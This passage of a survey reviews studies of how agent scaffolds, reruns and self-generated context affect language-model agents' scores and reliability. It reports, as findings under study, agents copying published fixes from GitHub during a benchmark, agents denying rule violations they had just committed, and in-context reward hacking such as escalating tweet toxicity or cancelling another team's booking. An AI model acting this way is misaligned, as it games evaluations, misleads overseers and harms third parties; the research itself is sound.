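In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds, registering the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. GAIA consists of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model wrote a plan without access to tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The design called for five models to attempt 139 questions three times in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

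The table gives accuracy on the harder of the two levels tested (86 questions). It leaves out attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
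| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The main result, a 28-point gap for Opus between ReAct and the planner-actor-rater design, is hard to interpret for two reasons. The interface fault occurred mostly in the two planning scaffolds, and the gap falls to 14 points if the affected attempts count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The gap therefore combines the effects of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges.

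The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Opus's results differed by 1 point. Haiku did 26 points better with a rater (95% interval 17 to 36), and Gemini did 11 points better without one (95% interval 4 to 19).

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Anthropic's models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Strong models have little room to improve on easy questions with any scaffold, which may explain the shrinking gap there even if capable models don't generally depend less on their scaffold.

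### Dividing up the variation

*MedicalHarness* provides a way to separate these effects. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code. Every combination attempted 107 medical tasks three times with different random seeds, which makes 8,025 runs. The tasks cover clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and hospital administration in a browser. For each group of tasks, they write the average score of a model m in a scaffold h as

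score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average. The model effect αₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and the scaffold effect βₕ is how far the scaffold's average does. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of the average for a model-scaffold pair after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ, and ε is the difference between one run and its pair's average. Squaring αₘ, βₕ, γₘₕ and ε and summing each over all runs divides the total variation into four shares.

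An invented example shows why the interaction between model and scaffold needs its own term. Suppose model A scores 50% in one scaffold and 60% in another, while model B scores 40% and 30%. Both scaffolds average 45%, so the scaffold effect is zero, but switching from the first to the second raises A's score by 10 points and lowers B's by 10. The model accounts for 80% of the variation and the interaction for the other 20%.

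On average across the four groups of tasks, Wang and colleagues attribute 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between the two and 18% to differences between repeated runs. The interaction's share probably overstates the real effect, because averaging three runs leaves some random variation, which the formula counts as interaction. With 25 model-scaffold pairs and three runs each, run-to-run variation of this size would produce an interaction share of about 6% even if every scaffold suited every model equally well.

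The shares also depend on what the researchers compared. On the long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for 40% of the variation. Changing the model matters more on these histories than changing the scaffold across all five models, but changing the scaffold matters more among the three models the study covers in most detail. Including a wider range of models would raise the model's share, and including a worse scaffold would raise the scaffold's. The "quarter" applies to these 25 combinations on these tasks and shouldn't be treated as a general constant.

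Zhang and colleagues say that a grid of models and scaffolds could refute their position if the model mattered more than the scaffold on long tasks among comparable models. The full grid in *MedicalHarness* has that result in all four groups of tasks. It isn't a decisive refutation, because their claim concerns frontier models and *MedicalHarness* tested mid-sized ones with up to 120 billion parameters.

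Many of the scaffold differences arose because some runs ended without an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that a model answered in all five scaffolds, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Those questions may be the easier ones, so this comparison could understate the scaffold's influence on quality. With one model, the ZeroClaw scaffold reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. Such a run fails because of the loop and its stopping rule, even if the model could do the calculation.

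Wang and colleagues also built a simple scaffold in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Removing the written plan that the model received at every turn lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks by 18 points. The model worked for a median of 176.5 turns with the plan and stopped after 63 without it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's browser score did not change when the plan was removed. Removing the summaries of old history lowered both models' browser scores. Qwen's fell from 44% to about 5% because the history overflowed its context limit in 67 of 72 runs.

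### More tokens, similar scores

Two studies of coding agents found large differences in cost between scaffolds but little difference in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks, once each. One model passed 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and the other passed 38%, 46% and 46%. Only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's failure counts imply slightly fewer solved tasks than these rates do, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

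OpenCode used roughly 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With one model, OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens and Goose about 28,000. With the other, they used about 1.5 million and 37,000. The number of turns was similar, so the difference must come from the tokens per turn.

The size of this gap is somewhat doubtful. Goose's figures work out to 550 to 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Agents normally resend their instructions and history with every call, and 750 tokens leaves little room for either. Goose reports only a total, and it may count resent text differently from the other scaffolds. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap, along with context growth and the way each scaffold writes out its tools.

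The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was broadly similar for both models. Goose mostly stopped without a solution, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong one or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The setup explains part of this, since OpenCode had no turn limit and so could not fail by reaching one.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, by running each with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scaffolds change quickly, and the five projects it surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. When an agent gets worse after an update, users tend to blame the model.

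Across the 35 releases, the share of bugs fixed showed no statistically significant improvement, while later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. A test with only 50 tasks could easily miss a real gain of a few points, so the result is better evidence that token and tool use rose than that quality stagnated. Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages the context. This pattern is expected if the scaffold acts on the model mainly through its inputs, but a correlation across releases is weak evidence of cause.

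Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that every harmful change they documented had passed the project's automated tests, which check the scaffold's code without running a full benchmark. Studying the scaffold alone had therefore failed to reveal how the system would behave, and studying the model alone has the same problem.

### The rerun as a yardstick

Running the same system twice also changes its results, because the model samples its outputs at random and small differences grow over a long run. A comparison of scaffolds therefore needs to show that changing the scaffold affects the results more than rerunning the same system does. Liu and Han (2026) made this comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, using seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They tested all seven models on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench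 Verified and four of the models on 445 other tasks from the benchmark, and they reran every model in at least one scaffold.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks that one run solves and another does not. On the 45 hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% between repeated runs with nothing changed, 13% between runs with different scaffolds, and 26% between runs with different models and the same scaffold.

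The agents also edited similar files across runs. Liu and Han compared the sets of files that two runs edited on the same task, scoring identical sets as 1. The average score was 0.80 for repeated runs, 0.79 for runs in different scaffolds, and 0.74 for runs with different models. They also found no tasks on which a particular scaffold reliably succeeded. In tests with two Qwen models, there were 12 tasks on which only one of two scaffolds succeeded in each round. The same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 of these tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on the other 7.

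Flip rates also explain how single runs make scaffold effects look larger than they are. Suppose two equally good systems disagree on a fraction f of n tasks, and each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other. The difference between their pass rates then has a standard deviation of

√(f / n)

If 13% of 50 tasks change outcome between repeat runs, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of about 5 points. If a researcher tests three equally good scaffolds once each, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is about 6 points. Vats and Golev tested three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found gaps of 2 and 8 points.

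The problem gets worse as the number of systems grows, because the best score is more likely to be lucky and the worst unlucky. At the flip rates Liu and Han measured, 35 identical releases tested once each on 50 tasks would typically show a gap of 11 to 15 points between the best and the worst. Confidence intervals don't automatically solve this, because the highest score minus the lowest can never be negative, so its interval can exclude zero even when the systems don't differ. Starace reports a gap of 4 points between the highest and lowest of three scores for GPT-5.5 on the easier questions, with an interval from 1 to 12, but the intervals for comparisons between two particular scaffolds all include zero.

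Larger task sets help a lot, but a single run can still mislead by showing a scaffold effect that another run doesn't. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each scaffold on the 445 tasks. In the first round, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

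Some differences between scaffolds were too large to dismiss as noise. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23 points. On the 445 tasks, its results in those two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every run with each of the three scaffolds.

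The difference in cost between scaffolds also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, but under 10% more with Opus 5.5. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each call, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and the history grew with each step.

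These results limit what earlier single-run studies can support, but they don't show that scaffolds never matter. All three scaffolds were mature products, and Liu and Han cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A scaffold could also have a small consistent advantage even if the flip rates are equal. In most comparisons of a single model on the 445 tasks, the intervals were too wide to exclude a difference of 2 points.

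### Compliance with rules

Pass rates measure skill, but for safety it matters at least as much whether a scaffold makes an agent more or less willing to do something forbidden. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase European law on areas like consumer credit and money laundering. The study ran four open-weight models on 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for 3,120 conversations in total. A program checked the recorded actions and messages for rule violations and for refusals to do things the rules allowed.

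The five scaffolds differed in how they gave the model information and control. One looked up all the relevant facts in advance and prompted the model for a single decision. Another gave the model the bank's manual and let it call tools step by step. The other three modified this loop: one made the model search for the relevant rules, one added a long and harmless customer history, and one had a second copy of the model review each action and message.

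Averaged over the models, the share of correctly handled cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. The scaffold's effect was statistically significant for two models, borderline for a third (p = 0.07) and undetectable for the fourth. The largest gap between scaffolds was 11.5 points, for qwen3.8-flash-next, which was the most compliant of the four models with a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. The test for whether scaffold effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, which Huyut describes as suggestive. Each model handled each case only once per scaffold, so this study, unlike Liu and Han's, cannot separate these differences from variation between reruns.

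In every scaffold, the models often miscounted days and so processed credit withdrawals after the 14-day deadline. They handled only 67–71% of withdrawal cases correctly. The reviewer cut overall rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% but did not improve the handling of withdrawals, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. A researcher could have anticipated this failure by testing the models on date arithmetic, without running any agent. The prediction claim depends on dispositions of this kind.

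An exploratory analysis found that in 26% of violations, the agent denied what it had just done. Someone who read only the messages would have recorded those cases as correct refusals.

### What a scaffold effect can show

The reduction claim allows a scaffold to change a score by any amount, so none of these results counts against it, even the 34-point gap. Testing the claim would require giving the model identical inputs under different scaffolds, and these studies deliberately let the inputs vary.

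These experiments do count against the common practice of using a model's score in one scaffold to predict its score in another. Liu and Han's results suggest that the prediction would usually be right to within a few points for a strong model on ordinary bug repairs in mature scaffolds. For Haiku on the harder GAIA questions, it could be wrong by 26 points.

A scaffold effect would be fairly harmless if it were the same for every model. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, zero interaction would mean that

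score of m in scaffold 2 = score of m in scaffold 1 + (β₂ − β₁)

A researcher can measure the correction β₂ − β₁ with any one model and apply it to all the others only if the scaffold and model do not interact, because an interaction makes the correct adjustment differ between models. On GAIA, adding a rater raised Haiku's score by 26 points but lowered Gemini's by 11, so applying Haiku's correction to Gemini would predict a large gain instead of a loss.

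Some interactions arise partly because changes are measured in percentage points. A scaffold that halves every model's failures adds 30 points for a model that fails 60% of the time but only 5 for one that fails 10% of the time, even though the ratio is the same. Rescaling can't remove an interaction when the direction of the effect reverses, as it did between Haiku and Gemini. Starace's statistical test partly accounts for the scale problem by using odds instead of percentages, and it showed a clear interaction (p < 0.0001) however the errors were treated. The search tool used each provider's own search service where one was available, so the difference between Haiku and Gemini may partly reflect their search engines. But this doesn't explain why the choice between the two planning scaffolds mattered greatly for Haiku and hardly at all for Opus, since both are Anthropic models.

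The environment can make a prediction wrong in the same way. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. An agent's benchmark score with web access would have been a poor guide to how well it repairs a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

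An interaction between model and scaffold rules out a fixed correction, but a researcher who understands its cause may still be able to predict it. Liu and Han traced OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B to a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at its limit failed. On a set of affected tasks, a higher limit raised the number of successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076). A researcher could find the missing continuation in OpenCode's code and separately measure the model's tendency to write at length. It is harder to predict how often responses would reach the limit, because their length depends on the files, errors and earlier attempts already in the context.

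## How the system produces its own inputs

The system produces many of those files, errors and earlier attempts itself. In the coding example, the test failure was in the context at turn 3 because the model had asked to run the tests at turn 2, and a different request would have put different text there. Contexts that contain or result from the system's earlier outputs are self-generated inputs. During a long run, they can soon make up most of what the model receives.

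This is a problem for the picture behind step 4. Describing an agent as the model running on some input distribution suggests that the distribution comes first and the model then responds to it. In an agent, the model's responses help to create the distribution. Let dₜ(s) be the probability that a run is in state s at turn t. With C and U as before, and leaving out the observation o for brevity,

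dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₜ(s) × p(y | C(s)) × U(s′ | s, y), summed over all states s and outputs y

The model's own probabilities appear on the right-hand side, so using a different model will usually change later states and contexts, even with the same scaffold, task and environment. Contexts collected from one model's runs may therefore be a poor sample of those another model would receive.

Someone who knew p, C, U and the starting state, and had unlimited computing power, could work through the sum and specify the input distribution before the system runs, though critics sometimes conclude that nobody can. But a researcher who doesn't yet know how the model behaves can't write down the contexts first and then study the model on them. How much this matters depends on how differently the model behaves once its own outputs are in the context. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs had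 a theory of this problem long before language-model agents existed.

### A bound from imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying a teacher. The usual method records the states the teacher passes through and the action the teacher takes in each, then trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to make the same choices. A steering policy that learns from a good driver gets many examples of a car in the middle of the road and few of a car half on the grass. A small mistake can put the car on the grass, where the policy has learned little about how to steer.

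Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after its first disagreement and pays the full cost at every remaining step. A first disagreement at step t then costs at most T − t + 1. If εₜ is the probability of disagreeing at step t, the expected extra cost is at most

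T ε₁ + (T − 1) ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

The last step holds because ε is the average of the εₜ. If a policy has an error rate of 0.1% and the task takes 100 steps, a researcher who tested the policy only on the teacher's states would expect 0.1 mistakes per run, but the upper bound on the extra cost is 10.

Some problems do produce quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose it errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to use its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps. This can happen if each item has two possible values and the program has to copy the last one. A single slip then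 makes every later item wrong until a second slip reverses it. The program does not become less reliable as it goes, since it miscopies 1% of the time throughout.

The remedy that Ross and Bagnell proposed with Gordon, called DAgger, is to train on the states the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, the teacher labels each state the learner visited with the action the teacher would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. If ε now stands for the error rate in the learner's own states, the bound on the extra cost becomes

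u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. When the teacher could repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with T. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. So even a low error rate on the right states guarantees little if mistakes are hard to undo.

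Ross and colleagues also address what would later become the prediction claim. They assume that the environment's workings are unknown and complex, and infer that we can't compute which states a policy will reach and can only sample them by running it. The assumption would be false for a task with simple known rules, but it's hard to dispute for an agent that browses the web.

Theorists have since found that a program which only copies a teacher need not fall further behind the teacher as the task length T grows, under suitable conditions that include a fixed range for the total cost of a run. Their experiments were consistent with this, and on Atari games the shortfall shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which holds for a given ε. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so ε can fall as T rises. If it falls in proportion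 to 1/T, the bound T²ε remains the same fraction of the maximum cost, T, at every length.

All of this applies only loosely to language models, because a deployed agent has no teacher whose states could serve as the reference, and its developers have usually done more than train it to copy people. But a low error rate in one set of states still guarantees little about how a system will perform when its own actions lead it into others.

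### One percent and ten percent

A model with just two error rates is enough to show the size of the problem. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps when its history is clean and on 10% of steps once the history contains any error. A researcher who tests it on clean histories would predict 1 error in 100 steps. In the loop, the chance that the history is still clean before step t is 0.99 to the power t − 1, so the expected number of errors is

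Σ [0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.10 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ⁻¹)] ≈ 4.3, summed over t = 1 to 100

The average hides two kinds of run. About 37% of runs contain no errors at all, and the rest contain 6.8 on average.

How long the error rate stays high after a mistake matters as much as the two rates. If it returns to 1% as soon as the model gets one step right, the loop produces about 1.1 errors in 100 steps, close to the 1 expected from the test on clean histories.

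| Steps | Predicted from clean histories | Loop, if the damage is permanent | Loop, if one correct step repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 91 | 11 |

Both error rates are properties of the model. A researcher could measure them with single calls, some with clean histories and some with histories that contain an error, and then calculate the figure of 4.3 without running the loop. The prediction of 1 error was wrong because the test sampled the wrong contexts, not because the loop added anything to the model.

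That calculation depends on knowing that only one feature of the history matters. With real models, a researcher would have to find out whether a second error makes things worse, whether some kinds of error do more harm than others, and how long the effect lasts.

### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured some of these things in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task simple enough to control completely. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one or more words, and the model replies with the running total of all the values so far. If the first turn supplies "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct reply is 57. If the next supplies "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct reply is −39. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

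The first tests used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The models stayed nearly perfect when Sinha and colleagues tested dictionary lookup and addition separately, so those results did not predict the failures on the combined task.

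Some decline is inevitable even if a model never gets worse. If every step succeeds independently with probability q and one error ruins the run, the chance of t perfect steps is qᵗ, which falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

steps. That is about 69 steps for q = 0.99 and 693 for q = 0.999. If models worked this way, a one-step test would tell a researcher everything about longer runs. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. The decline was therefore not the carrying forward of old mistakes, as in the copying example. The models were getting worse at the step itself.

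Sinha and colleagues tested whether models do worse simply because the context has grown longer or because it contains their own mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

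Larger models overcame the first effect but not the second. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the history filled with errors. The proposed explanation is that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. After a long series of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum, and larger models are better at predicting it.

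Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which write a long chain of reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue correct answers over likely continuations. Or the software may have helped by deleting each turn's reasoning before the next, so that the model thought about every turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

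The task may have made this unusually easy. All the words stay in the context, so a model can ignore its old totals and add up the values again from the beginning. An agent that has left a file half edited can't ignore its earlier output as easily, because the file has changed.

A scaffold can reduce self-conditioning by removing the model's earlier errors from the context. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma3-12B sustained its accuracy for longer, and shorter windows worked better. Dropping old turns suits a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but in other tasks the deleted text might include an instruction that still applies. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns but used up their context sooner. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic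 mistakes while checking.

### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models are vulnerable to errors of another kind. They gave 11 models problems from 8 sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model tried the problems with no help, then again with one or two wrong attempts at the same problem in its context. The researchers told the models to check each attempt before writing their own solution.

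The table gives the share of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 university-run mathematics tournament, HMMT, with 16 answers per problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
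| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report a typical loss of 10 to 20%, and most open-weight models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. Several losses on other tasks were much larger. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B fell from 57.6% to 34.2% with one wrong draft and to 23.3% with two. The strongest commercial models lost little, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on the mathematics problems.

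These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the models supplying the drafts solved inconsistently, and used only wrong drafts in the main comparison. A real history also contains correct work, which generally improved the results.

The Game of 24 made it possible to see how the drafts influenced the answers. In this puzzle, the player combines four whole numbers with basic arithmetic to make exactly 24, so each attempt has a tree structure that a program can compare with another. When models had a wrong draft in their context, their attempts were closer in structure to that draft than their unaided attempts were, even though they were trying to write a new solution.

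Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong, their accuracy fell substantially on every task in this test except the general-knowledge questions. Cheng and colleagues also examined just the answers in which a model had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On these, the Nemotron models did about as well as without a draft, and sometimes better. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its unaided level even though this selection favors good answers, so a model can recognize an error and still be influenced by it.

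Most of the drafts in these tests came from other models, so the contexts were not strictly self-generated. In a further experiment, GPT-OSS-20B received its own last answer as the next draft, whether right or wrong, over many rounds, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the same model instead produced independent answers and software took the most common one, accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers. The independent answers all started from the same context, like the ten tries in the earlier example.

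The drop after a wrong draft does not by itself imply that repeated revision makes a model worse. Let q be the current share of correct drafts, a the chance of a correct answer after a wrong draft, and b the chance after a correct one. The next round's accuracy is

b × q + a × (1 − q)

The table gives q = 0.586 and a = 0.205 for GPT-OSS-20B. If all problems are treated as alike, the first revision lowers accuracy only when b is below about 0.86, meaning the model makes more than one in seven correct drafts wrong. Predicting the loop therefore requires measuring b, which the test with wrong drafts does not do. The calculation is rough because wrong drafts are more common on hard problems.

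Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found that a draft was wrong. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised the model's accuracy when given one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. Its accuracy with no draft was 51.9%. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts. Developers may not want to remove all influence of earlier outputs, since an agent that ignored its history could not build on its own progress.

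### Whether the findings conflict

Qwen3 models with reasoning resisted the errors in the running sum but lost accuracy when they received wrong drafts. Both studies used the same model family, so differences between the models probably don't fully explain this. The difference in contexts seems more important. In the running sum, the errors were bare numbers from earlier turns, and the model could bypass them. In the other experiments, the errors were worked attempts at the same problem the model had to solve, and the prompt told it to examine them. Resistance to one kind of error apparently doesn't carry over to the other, so no single measure can describe how sensitive a model is to its own mistakes.

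Agents' histories contain both kinds of error, as well as mistakes that have changed the outside world. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B, apparently with reasoning enabled, on two sets of tasks in which an agent uses software tools over many turns. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps contained errors and whether the agent later corrected them.

Errors occurred in 84% of runs and 19% of steps. The agent later recovered from only 19% of the erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any. On τ²-bench, where an agent has to follow a company's rules while talking to a simulated customer, it did so in 3% of those runs. These numbers depend on what the judge counted as an error, though Li and Cai averaged three rounds of judging.

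A model can resist self-conditioning and still recover poorly from its mistakes. It might perform each new step as well as ever but fail to notice that it booked the wrong flight twenty turns ago. In the imitation-learning bound, self-conditioning raises ε, the chance of a new mistake, while poor recovery raises u, the loss caused by an old one. The recovery figures also can't establish self-conditioning by themselves, because difficult tasks produce many errors whether or not one error leads to another, and nobody edited these histories to separate the two explanations.

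Self-generated inputs can also help an agent correct its mistakes. In one recorded run, the agent had to set a spending limit in US dollars equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. In its first action, it converted the amount but set the limit to 20,000 anyway. The next context contained both the conversion result and the mistaken limit, which allowed the model to identify the mismatch in its reasoning and set the limit to 2,857.14 in its next action.

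Li and Cai also trained the model to recover from its mistakes and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary method reduced errors but left the recovery rate, the share of errors the agent recovered from, almost unchanged. Their method raised that rate by about 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary one. The gain is small, but it suggests that error rates and recovery rates can change separately.

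Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar was involved in roughly 20% of failures on the GAIA general-assistant questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of household tasks described in text. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiments with rewritten histories because they rely on judgments about what caused each failure. An agent may repeat an action because its history contains that action, or because it was unable to find a better one from the start.

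### In-context reward hacking

A loop can also go wrong even when every step looks like a success. Reward hacking usually means that a model learns during training to raise its score in ways its developers didn't intend. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that happens during use, in which an agent causes harmful side effects while pursuing an objective over several rounds of feedback.

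"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" gives the example of an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent may retrieve its earlier tweets into the context and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. This can happen without any change to the weights, because the pressure to escalate comes from text about what has worked so far.

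Pan and colleagues distinguish two processes. In output refinement, the agent uses feedback to keep improving the same kind of output, as with the tweets. In policy refinement, feedback changes how the agent goes about the task. In an invented example, an agent has to book a meeting room, is told that every room is taken, and cancels another team's booking. The first request was harmless, and if it had succeeded, the model might never have considered canceling anything.

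Tests on a fixed dataset miss both processes because the dataset supplies every context in advance. The context for the agent's tenth tweet contains its nine earlier tweets and the public's reaction to them, none of which existed before the run. A researcher who asked the model for a single tweet might find it civil. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that static evaluations cannot capture the most harmful behavior.

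The argument is convincing for ordinary datasets of unrelated prompts, but weaker for a dataset built to resemble the loop. A researcher could write a history in which the more hostile tweets received more attention, give it to the model in a single call and check whether the next tweet is even more hostile. This would reveal the tendency to escalate without running the agent, but not how far the escalation goes after fifty rounds, which depends on what real readers reward. Readers' reactions are part of U in the formula for dₜ, and they can't be worked out from knowledge of the model.

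### Editing the history

A defender of the reduction claim can accept all of these findings and cite several as support. In the running-sum experiment, the researchers changed the earlier answers in the context, and the model's accuracy changed with them, although the weights were the same in every condition. Errors that the researchers planted were enough to produce this effect.

A corrected history restored the largest models to nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100, so earlier mistakes seem to affect these models through the text. By contrast, a person who has made ten errors in a row may be tired or discouraged, and a corrected copy of their notes would not fix that. The experiment shows that the context is one route for the effect, but the claim that it is the only route still rests on the earlier points about settings, caches and fixed weights.

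The same method may also lend some support to the prediction claim. A researcher can edit histories, measure the model's responses in single calls and then calculate what a loop should do, as in the example with the 1% and 10% error rates. Results from GPT-OSS-20B provide modest evidence for this. Wrong drafts in single calls harmed its performance more than that of most other models, and its performance also declined when it repeatedly revised its own work. But this is only one model, and the single-call results suggested the direction of the change but not its size.

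Choosing which histories to edit is harder outside a laboratory task. In the running-sum task, the researchers could describe a history by one number, the share of wrong answers. A coding agent can misread a file, repair the wrong function, or write a test that passes for the wrong reason, and each of these errors leaves different text behind. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict long-task reliability.

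For now, the practical way to get realistic histories is to record them. A researcher could collect a few hundred runs, take contexts from just after typical mistakes, and vary them one call at a time to learn which features change the model's next output. These experiments would study the model alone, but to be informative they would need histories produced by running the system.

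## What memory, summaries and other agents put into the context

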